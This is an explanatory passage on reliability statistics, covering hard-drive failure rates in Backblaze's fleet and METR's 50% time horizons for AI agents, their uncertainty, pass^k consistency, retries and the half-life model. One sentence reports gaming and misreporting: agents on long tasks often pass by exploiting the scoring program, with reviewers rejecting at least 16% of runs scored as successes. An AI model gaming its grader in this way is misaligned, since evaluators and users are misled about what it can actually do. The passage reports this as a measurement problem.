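Schroeder and Gibson fitted a Weibull distribution to the times between drive replacements in a whole machine and found a shape parameter between 0.7 and 0.8. A value below 1 means the hazard falls over time, so the longer the machine has gone without a replacement, the less likely it is to need one soon. This is compatible with a hazard that rises as each drive ages, because that hazard depends on the drive's age rather than the time since the machine's last replacement.

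### The Backblaze fleet

The cloud storage company Backblaze has published daily records of its drives since 2013. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) reports 1,498 failures among 354,415 drives from April to June 2026, equivalent to 1.73% a year. The rate for all of 2025 was 1.36% (Backblaze, 2026).

Datasheets now list much longer times between failures than they did in 2007. Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba's *MG11 Product Manual* all give 2.5 million hours for the drives below, equivalent to a failure rate of 0.35% a year. The table compares the failures expected at that rate with those in Doyle's data.

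| Drive | Average age | Expected failures | Actual failures | Actual yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate 24 TB (ST24000NM002H) | 12 months | 8 | 78 | 3.30% |
| Toshiba 24 TB (MG11ACA24TE) | 6 months | 8 | 13 | 0.58% |
| Western Digital 22 TB (WUH722222ALE6L4) | 19 months | 40 | 63 | 0.55% |

Chance could explain the Toshiba result, but not the Seagate one. A buyer who relied on the datasheets would have expected all three models to be equally reliable. Toshiba's figure also comes with conditions, including an average surface temperature of 40 °C or less and no more than 550 terabytes read and written a year.

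The fleet average hides equally large differences among older drives. Two 12-terabyte models made by HGST had average ages of 78 and 84 months. The younger model failed at 1.08% a year and the older one at 7.63%, a much larger difference than six months of ageing would normally produce.

Backblaze's drives now last longer before their failure rate climbs. The company's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* compares failure rates by drive age in three analyses. The annual rate peaked at 13.7% in the 2013 analysis, at a little over three years old, at 14.2% in the 2021 analysis, at seven years and nine months, and at 4.25% in the 2025 analysis, at ten years and three months. Better drives may not be the only cause, because the company used to buy consumer drives and remove them from their cases, and it now retires many drives that still work.

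The effect of age also varies by manufacturer. Siemroth and Park analysed 443,156 Backblaze drives in *Are There Manufacturer Differences in Hard-Drive Reliability?*, counting drives retired in working order as having survived until they were retired. The monthly failure rate of Toshiba drives more than quadrupled by the age of 60 months, while Seagate's stayed fairly stable. Comparing the manufacturers' overall failure rates can therefore mislead if one manufacturer's drives are older.

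### Why engineers still use the mean

The mean remains useful because failure rates can be added. Suppose a machine stops whenever its pump or motor fails. The pump has an MTBF of 2,000 hours and the motor 6,000. In 1,000 hours, the pump fails 0.5 times on average and the motor 0.17 times. Together they stop the machine 0.67 times, so its MTBF is 1,500 hours. An engineer can't combine two medians or two B10 lives like this without knowing how each part's failures are distributed over time.

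The mean is also the right number for estimating how many spares a large operation will use in the long run. If 100 machines each contain one part with a mean life of 1,000 hours, and mechanics replace each part when it fails, they will eventually use about 100 parts every 1,000 hours. This is true for all three Weibull shapes in the earlier example, because after many replacements the parts in service are of mixed ages. When all the machines are new, however, the number of replacements depends on the shape. In the first 500 hours, the machines would need about 50 replacements if the shape is 1, but only about nine if it is 3.

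A company can average costs in the same way. Siemroth and Park assume that replacing a failed drive costs $100, that a typical Seagate drive has a 2% chance of failing each year, and that an HGST drive has 41% of that risk. Over ten years, the HGST drive saves an average of $11.80 in replacement costs, so it is worth paying up to $11.80 more for it. The company can calculate this without knowing when in those ten years the failures occur.

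A stock of spares must still allow for variation around the average. At Backblaze's rate of 1.73%, a company with 10,000 drives would replace about 173 a year. If the failures were independent, a stock of about 195 would be enough in 19 years out of 20. The company would need more if failures came in clusters, as they did in the supercomputer.

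## How comparable are the 50% time horizons of two AI models?

The 50% time horizon puts AI models from different years on one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. Most benchmarks could not measure the gap between them, because Opus 4.6 gets nearly everything right on a test easy enough for GPT-4 to pass in part. METR's tasks vary so much in length that both models pass some and fail others.

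Human time is also an easy unit to understand. Most people have some idea of what four minutes or twelve hours of work involves. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index compares AI models across years by combining many benchmarks, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that its scores are harder to interpret because they don't correspond to anything outside the index. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) calls human time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, though Cotra works at METR. The unit also allows forecasts that others can check. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered that much too low and guessed more than 100 hours.

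### How fast horizons have grown

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. On METR's chart, the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth. The method does not force this pattern, because the calculation of a horizon does not use the AI model's release date.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI models on a larger set of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time of the horizons was still 196 days. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, because the horizons of older models went down and those of newer ones went up. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

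The most recent figures are from Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

| Published | AI models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
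|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | frontier models, longer tasks | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The rates differ mainly because they cover different periods, and they are compatible if growth sped up around 2024. Other evidence suggests that it did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability around when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in 2024. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may be weaker for tasks whose results are hard to verify.

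A forecaster still has to decide which period's trend to extend. The rate since 2024 gives almost five times as much growth in a year as the long-run rate, but it is based on fewer AI models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, whose estimated 50% time horizon is 12 hours. The interval runs from a little less than half the estimate to more than five times it.

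The interval's upper bound is so high because METR had few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. An evaluator needs tasks on both sides of the point where success falls to 50% to locate it. According to Cotra, the set included 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. No task took longer than thirty hours, so any horizon beyond that is an extrapolation from the fitted curve.

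A small change in the results can move the horizon a long way. METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.6, calculated from its 50% horizon of 12 hours and its 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Suppose an agent with that slope completes half of all 16-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is 16 hours. If it completed 60% of them instead, its horizon would be 31 hours, and at 70% it would be 66 hours. With 19 tasks, ten percentage points is about two tasks.

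METR needs harder tasks to measure longer time horizons, just as Trevan needed a weaker dose when all 30 mice in a group died. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Adding long tasks narrows the confidence intervals. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate under the original task set to 2.3 times under Time Horizon 1.1, which added long tasks. But long tasks are expensive to time. METR had usable human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Extra runs of the existing tasks would help much less, since an agent usually gets the same result each time it repeats a task.

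### Sources of error outside the interval

METR's confidence interval accounts for the choice of tasks and chance differences between runs, but not for errors in the human times or the analyst's choice of method. In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much the omitted factors matter, using Opus 4.6 as the main example because it was closest to the limit of the task set. The table lists estimates of Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon, beginning with the first published, which comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

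| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As first published | about 14 h 30 min |
| After correcting a fitting mistake | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The fitting mistake was a term in METR's calculation that made every curve slightly too shallow. It lengthened the horizons of the strongest AI models and shortened those of the weakest, which exaggerated the gap between them.

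About 15% of the tasks are publicly available, so AI models might have been trained on them. Leaving them out changes most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Most of that drop comes from a handful of machine learning tasks in RE-Bench. On one of them, which involves training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. On three others, Opus 4.5 succeeded 25 to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86 to 100% of the time.

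Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this type of problem, so METR regards the successes as genuine. These successes still have a large effect on the comparison with Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice as long when all tasks are included, but only about one and a half times as long on the private tasks alone.

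METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths estimated without a usable timing are within a factor of four. These errors make the longest tasks in the set look longer, on average, than they are. For example, among tasks that truly take eight hours, the ones that happened to go to slow workers are recorded as twelve- or fifteen-hour tasks. An AI model that completes the longest tasks therefore gets too long a horizon.

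To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the estimated 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%. The method is imprecise, and METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60% for the leading AI models. METR found little effect on the 50% horizons of AI models earlier than Opus 4.5. Noise in the human times therefore probably exaggerates the newest AI models' lead over older ones.

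Failures on easy tasks can raise a model's measured 50% time horizon. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that every run on a task shorter than 15 minutes was a success, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. The same alteration made little difference to other AI models, whose horizons were further from the limit of the task set. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and there are too few long tasks to constrain it. For Opus 4.6, reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and changed the 80% horizon even more.

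On long tasks, agents often pass by exploiting the scoring program. Metavert cites a finding that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Comparing two agents is therefore fair only if the reviewers catch cheating equally well in both.

Most of the alternatives METR tried shortened the horizons of recent AI models, and most results stayed inside the published intervals. The last estimate in the table is almost exactly at the lower limit for Opus 4.6. Some other corrections would lengthen horizons. Horizons rose by 28 to 47% when *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the failed human attempts that METR discards.

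### Why the growth rate is more reliable

ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, repeated METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

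An error shared by all the tasks doesn't affect how fast time horizons grow. If every human completion time were 2.3 times too long, every horizon would be too. On a logarithmic chart, all the points would move up by the same distance, so the slope of the line through them wouldn't change.

Errors in single horizons matter less for the doubling time because the trend covers a wide range. The horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings, in 35 months. That is about 4.7 months per doubling. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were only 6 hours, there would have been 6.5 doublings, at 5.4 months each. An error of a factor of two in the final horizon therefore changes the doubling time by only 15%. A trend fitted to many AI models depends even less on any one of them.

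Errors that vary with task length can distort the doubling time. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most capable people. If those people worked twice as fast as the people who timed the short tasks, a 12-hour task would have taken the second group 24 hours. There would then have been 8.5 doublings since GPT-4, and the doubling time would be 4.1 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

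The trend also has some support outside software. METR applied the method to other kinds of tasks and found similar exponential growth, although the horizons were very different.

### Does every doubling represent the same gain?

On METR's chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as high as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether the two steps represent equal progress by reanalysing the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1.

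They used item-response theory, a set of methods that examiners developed for school and university tests. Each task has a difficulty and each AI model has an ability, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. The analyst estimates both from the record of passes and failures. A task that only the strongest AI models complete gets a high difficulty, however long it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian then examined how this difficulty changes with human time. In simplified form, their equation is

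log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where α is the AI model's ability, β is a slope shared by all the AI models, and f is a function that converts human time into average difficulty. METR's logistic curve makes f a straight line, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline instead, which is a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. They required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer.

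The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's set, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is on average hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes 3 minutes. An AI model that can handle tasks at the short end of this flat range therefore needs only slightly more ability to handle those at the long end.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of human time adds one point of difficulty outside the flat stretch and 0.2 points inside it. Going from 2 minutes to 30, all inside the flat stretch, takes 3.9 doublings and adds 0.78 points. An AI model that gained 0.78 points of ability could therefore lengthen its horizon fifteenfold, from 2 minutes to 30. The same gain would lengthen a one-hour horizon to only about 1 hour 43 minutes.

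Nguyen and Fithian tested the spline by repeatedly leaving out about a fifth of the task families, fitting the curves to the rest and predicting the results on the missing tasks. The spline predicted better than a straight line on all twelve of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement was for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 and GPT-4o period. Some of their new horizons were outside METR's original 95% intervals. The strongest AI models' curves hardly changed, so the flat stretch hardly affects comparisons between recent models.

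Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons match their estimates of ability almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match) once both are on the same scale. Their own improved horizons match those estimates less closely. METR fits its straight line to each AI model's results on every task, so the line measures overall ability well even where it is wrong about the length of task that the AI model completes half the time. Equal multiples of METR's published figures may therefore represent roughly equal gains in ability on these tasks, although the conversion into minutes is doubtful for the GPT-4 generation.

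None of this challenges the exponential trend, but it makes the trend harder to extend. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may flatten again, or rise more steeply, for tasks longer than those they studied. Extending a straight line would miss either change. Researchers would need to repeat the statistical check on tasks that take up to a working week before anyone could say that going from 20 hours to 40 is as large a step as going from one hour to two.

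Cotra also doubts, for a separate reason, that the scale keeps its meaning at that length. A team can usually split up a project that would take one person several months and finish it sooner, which isn't true of an hour of debugging. If most very long tasks are collections of tasks lasting a week or two, an AI model that reliably completed two-week tasks might need little further ability to manage much longer ones. Its horizon could then rise sharply without a matching improvement in ability. Cotra expects that some long projects won't divide so neatly, and mentions a colleague's proposal to measure the time a large team would need instead.

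Gregory Lewis objects more broadly in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same improvement in capability, the way one degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. He accepts that a higher score usually indicates a more capable AI model, but not that it shows how much more capable the model is. His objection also applies to Nguyen and Fithian's scale, because it defines difficulty by AI models' success on one set of tasks. A high position on such a scale also does not guarantee success at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

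### Large gaps and close rankings

METR's change of tasks in January 2026 provides a practical test, because the same AI models have a horizon from each set of tasks. The table gives both horizons for five of these models, in minutes, with 95% intervals.

| AI model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
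| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The models ranked in the same order on both sets of tasks, but the gaps between their horizons changed. The November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version's on the original tasks, but only 3% longer on the new ones. Opus 4.5's horizon went from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times, and GPT-5's went from 16 times the November GPT-4's to 59 times. GPT-5 is far ahead of GPT-4 on both sets, but calling it "16 times better" or "59 times better" would mostly reflect the choice of tasks.

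On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon is about 61 times that of the March GPT-4. If the errors in the two horizons are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the published intervals imply a 95% interval for this ratio of about 22 to 170, so no plausible error would reverse the order. GPT-5's horizon is also 1.8 times that of o3, but the same calculation gives an interval of 0.75 to 4.2. A ratio below 1 would put o3 ahead, so the published intervals don't establish which of the two has the longer horizon.

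Treating the errors in two AI models' horizons as independent overstates the uncertainty in their ratio when the horizons are similar. Both models attempt the same tasks, so if the long tasks happen to be unusually hard, both horizons will be too short and their ratio may still be about right. Trevan relied on errors cancelling in this way when he compared batches of insulin with a standard. The errors cancel less well when the horizons are very different. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take minutes and GPT-5's on tasks that take hours, so a new set of tasks can lower one and raise the other, as METR's did.

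The software that runs the AI model can also affect a close comparison. METR changed its evaluation software at the same time as its tasks, and tested several AI models on the original tasks with both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 1.3 times o3's with the old software (122 minutes against 94) and 2.1 times o3's with the new software (164 against 78). Part of the difference between these ratios was chance, but o3's average success rate was higher with the old software by more than chance would explain. On the larger set of tasks, changing the software made almost no difference to the three AI models that METR tested both ways, including o3.

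METR's underlying data is better than its chart for ranking two similar AI models. METR calculates each model's interval separately, using a fresh random selection of tasks each time. An analyst could instead apply each random selection to both models and calculate the ratio of their horizons. If the same model had the longer horizon in at least 95% of the selections, the ranking would be fairly secure for software tasks of this kind, even if the two published intervals overlapped.

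## Does a 50% time horizon mean that every task is a coin flip?

An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds in half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but those successes can be spread over the tasks in different ways. For example, if two agents attempt the same 100 two-hour tasks, Agent A might have a 50% chance of completing each one, while Agent B always completes the same 50 and never completes the rest. Both would complete about 50 tasks on a first attempt, so they have the same horizon.

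Repeated runs show the difference between the two agents. If a user runs each agent four times on every task and can reliably check the results, Agent A provides a correct result on about 94 of the 100 tasks, because the probability that it fails all four runs of a task is 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16. Agent B still completes 50. If the user needs all four runs to succeed, perhaps because the same job comes up every week, B is far better, since it does this on 50 tasks and A does it on about 6.

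Agent A's results vary by chance within each task, while Agent B's vary only between tasks, because tasks that take humans the same time differ in how hard they are for an agent (task heterogeneity). Trevan's imaginary group of mice was similarly mixed, with some sensitive and some resistant.

### Where real agents lie

METR places real agents between these two extremes. Its example is GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin flip, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only one task in 32.

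These thirds probably make GPT-5 look slightly more consistent than it is. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task will pass all six runs about half the time, and the task will then look like one it always completes.

The table adds an imaginary agent C, loosely based on GPT-5. It always completes one third of the tasks, always fails another third, and has a 50% chance of completing each of the rest.

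| Results on 100 two-hour tasks | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Completed at least once in four attempts | 94 | 50 | 65 |
| Completed in all four attempts | 6 | 50 | 35 |
| Chance of success after one success on the same task | 50% | 100% | 83% |
| Chance of success after one failure on the same task | 50% | 0% | 17% |

Other models show the same pattern. In METR's data on tasks of all lengths, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all passes or all failures. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on a task's length. That 60% is well above the one in 32 expected from coin flips, because many tasks are so short or so long for a given AI model that the result is nearly certain.

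Some of the extra agreement arises because certain tasks are harder for every AI model than their length suggests. Nguyen and Fithian account for this by estimating each task's difficulty, but they also had to allow for further agreement between the same model's runs on the same task. A task can suit one model and not another of similar overall ability.

Runs might also agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server fault that affects every run launched that afternoon. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, checked for this in METR's data by comparing pairs of runs launched together with pairs launched at different times. Those launched together did not agree noticeably more often, but the test was weak because in simulations it detected an extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

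### Measuring consistency with pass^k

The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. Its counterpart, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Agent A has a pass^4 of 6% and a pass@4 of 94%, while agent B has 50% on both.

To estimate pass^k for one task, an evaluator runs the agent n times, counts the successes c, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

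pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent passes six of eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 32%. That shortcut is too high on average, because a lucky result raises the fourth power more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

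A worse mistake is to raise the average success rate over all tasks to the power k. This gives 6% for both agents when k is 4, which is correct for A and far too low for B. The error is informative, however. For k = 2, the difference between pass^2 and the square of the average success rate is exactly the variance of the success chance between tasks. If p is the chance on one task and p̄ is the average over tasks, the total variance of a single result splits into two parts:

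p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first term on the right is the variance due to chance within tasks, and the second is the variance due to task heterogeneity. The total is 0.25 for all three agents in the table. All of A's variance is within tasks, and all of B's is between tasks. For C, 0.083 is within tasks and 0.167 is between them, so heterogeneity accounts for two thirds of the total.

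Estimating this split requires a minimum of two runs per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which used ten runs on each of 500 tasks, criticises other studies for reporting only the average success rate, too often from a single run. Repeated runs add less precision to the average itself. For an agent like C, going from one run per task to eight would reduce its standard error by only 16%, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it by 29%.

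### The horizon for four successes

Evaluators can also plot pass^4 against human time and find where it crosses 50%. Merlet Echavarría did this with METR's data in an October 2026 preprint, *The reliability gap*. According to Zhao, the resulting horizon was shorter than the single-run horizon by an average factor of 2.33 on METR's original tasks and 2.39 on Time Horizon 1.1. At those ratios, an agent with a two-hour single-run horizon would have a four-run horizon of about 50 minutes.

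If all tasks of a given length were alike and the hazard were constant, the factor would be 4. Four runs of a task would then carry the same total risk as one run of a task four times as long, so a two-hour horizon would shrink to 30 minutes. The smaller observed factor doesn't prove that tasks of the same length differ. Zhao shows that a constant hazard gives a factor of 4 even when they do, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A factor below 4 could instead mean that the hazard rises during a task.

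The agents' own success curves provide a better comparison because they require no assumption about the hazard. If all tasks of a given length were alike, pass^4 would be the single-run success rate raised to the fourth power. It would be 50% where the single-run rate is 84%, so the four-run horizon would equal the 84% horizon. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the 84% horizon is 5.3 times shorter than the 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.6, like that of Claude Opus 4.6, it is 16 times shorter.

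A factor of about 2.35 would require a slope of nearly 2. Most of the slopes that Zhao estimated from METR's data were below 1, so identical tasks can't explain the result. For an agent like B, the two horizons would be equal, and real agents are again somewhere between the extremes. The 80% horizon can't replace pass^k as a measure of consistency, because it also averages over easy and hard tasks.

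*Key Findings*, a summary of agent tests at Princeton University, also reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every AI model tested. An agent like B would have no gap. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that accuracy rose over two years of releases while overall reliability hardly improved.

### Retries and voting

Retrying a failed task works well for agent A, which has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, but is useless for agent B. For agent C, the benefit shrinks quickly because each failure makes it more likely that the task is one it can never do. Its chance of success is 50% on the first attempt, 17% after one failure, 10% after two and 6% after three.

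A user with more tasks than time should therefore try every task once before retrying any of them. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) likewise concludes that switching tasks after every attempt is the best policy when there is a large supply of tasks, a fixed budget and a reliable way to check results. In tests on coding problems, this policy solved substantially more of them for the same budget.

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) reports 20 new attempts at four tasks that an agent had failed in all five earlier runs, with the limit raised from 30 tool calls to 60. If the tasks had been coin flips, about ten attempts would have succeeded. Only one did, and it used 17 calls, which was within the original limit. Four tasks are too few to give a general success rate for retries, but the result is what we would expect if the agent's chance of success varied from task to task.

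The extra calls made no difference in that test, partly because 17 of the 20 attempts ended after the agent sent three invalid tool requests in a row. With a total of 60 calls per task, restarting after such a breakdown raised the success rate from 5% to 9%. All of the gain came from using the calls left over after a visible breakdown, and interrupting runs that were still working added nothing.

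A user who can't reliably check the agent's answers can run it several times and take the most common one. This suits tasks with a short answer, such as a number or a diagnosis, but not programming, because two working programs rarely match line for line. If every wrong run gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote of three runs raises a 70% chance of being right to 78% but lowers a 30% chance to 22%. Voting would then make the agent more like B, with more tasks that it nearly always gets right and more that it nearly always gets wrong. Voting works better if the wrong answers differ, because the right answer can then be the most common even when fewer than half of the runs produce it.

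### Predicting which tasks will fail

No one can predict which tasks agent A will fail, because nothing about the tasks distinguishes its successes from its failures. Agent B's failures are predictable in principle. A company could test B on last year's jobs, learn which kinds it completes, and give the others to people. If the company could sort the jobs perfectly, B would complete every job it received, even though its average success rate across all the jobs is 50%.

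How long a task takes people is not enough to predict whether B will complete it, since the tasks B completes and the ones it fails take people equally long. Agents' own confidence is not yet much help either. Princeton reports that recent AI models' stated confidence is closer to their actual accuracy on average, but that their ability to distinguish the tasks they will complete from those they will fail has stagnated. If an agent completed half its tasks and gave a confidence of 50% on every one, its confidence would match its average accuracy but would be useless for deciding which tasks to hand over.

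Disagreement between runs can be a sign that an answer is wrong. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* compared an agent's diagnoses of the same case across several runs. Agreement was a better sign of a correct diagnosis than the probabilities the AI model assigned to its own words. When the researchers withheld some of the evidence, accuracy and agreement both fell, but the probabilities did not reliably fall. Agreement still helped to separate right diagnoses from wrong ones.

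An agent can make the same mistake every time, so agreement between its runs does not guarantee a correct answer. The unanimous sets in METR's data include some in which an AI model failed every run. Without a scoring program, a user who sees matching answers could mistake a repeated error for a success.

### When the average is enough

The difference between A and B doesn't matter if each task is new, the agent attempts it once, and the user cares only about the total. Suppose 100 new two-hour tasks arrive, drawn at random from the same mix as the evaluation. Agent A completes about 50 because each run is a coin flip, and agent B completes about 50 because each new task has an even chance of being one it can do. The totals also vary by the same amount, with each agent completing between 40 and 60 tasks about 96% of the time.

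This works for a large backlog of unrelated software faults, if failures have minor consequences and someone can detect them. It doesn't work if the tasks recur. An office that gives agent A the same 100 reports every week will get about 50 successful reports each time, but a different set each week. Agent B will succeed on the same 50 every week, so the office can permanently assign the other 50 to staff.

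## Do AI agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, however much of the task it has already completed. Its 50% time horizon would then be a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent that completed half of its two-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its four-hour tasks and an eighth of its six-hour tasks.

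Ord dropped the half-life idea in February 2026 because METR's data appeared to show that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on. Later work found that, for most agents, success rates at different task lengths can't show whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises.

### A chain of subtasks

Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of short ones. Suppose a task consists of ten-minute subtasks, the agent has a 90% chance of completing each, and a single failure ruins the whole task. An hour's work contains six subtasks, so the chance of completing it is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Two hours' work contains twelve, so the chance is 28%, the square of 53%. The size of the subtasks makes no difference. Sixty one-minute subtasks with a success rate of 98.95% each also give 53%.

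This would explain why an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't reach a sixteen-hour horizon by doing one day's work twice. It has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

A half-life would also explain how horizons can grow quickly when single steps are already almost perfect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the number of steps an agent can complete half the time as ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is its success rate on one step. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases this number from 69 to 693. The formula assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Ord took the half-life model's fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that the agents of early 2025 were bad at recovering.

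Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. These curves matched the data better than METR's logistic curves for some agents and worse for others. Ord judged the two about equal overall and preferred the exponential because it has one adjustable number instead of two. The essay did not include a formal statistical comparison.

If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the uncertainty. The prediction is much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's fitted curve gives 1 hour 10 minutes.

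Human success rates don't fit a constant hazard either. On METR's chart of human attempts, about half succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% succeeded at twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of only 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of once for each hour and a half.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the pattern could arise because the chart combines people of different ability.

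### Ord's revised view

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which allow the hazard to rise or fall. Zhao reports that the fitted shape parameters were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. All are below 1, so the hazard falls if the success curve is read as a survival curve. Each time the elapsed human time doubles, the hazard falls by about 24% for a shape of 0.6 and about 35% for a shape of 0.37.

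The table shows the success rates that these shapes give for the same 50% time horizon.

| Human time of the task | Shape 1 (half-life) | Shape 0.6 | Shape 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The last figure for shape 0.37 matches the human attempts at twelve hours.

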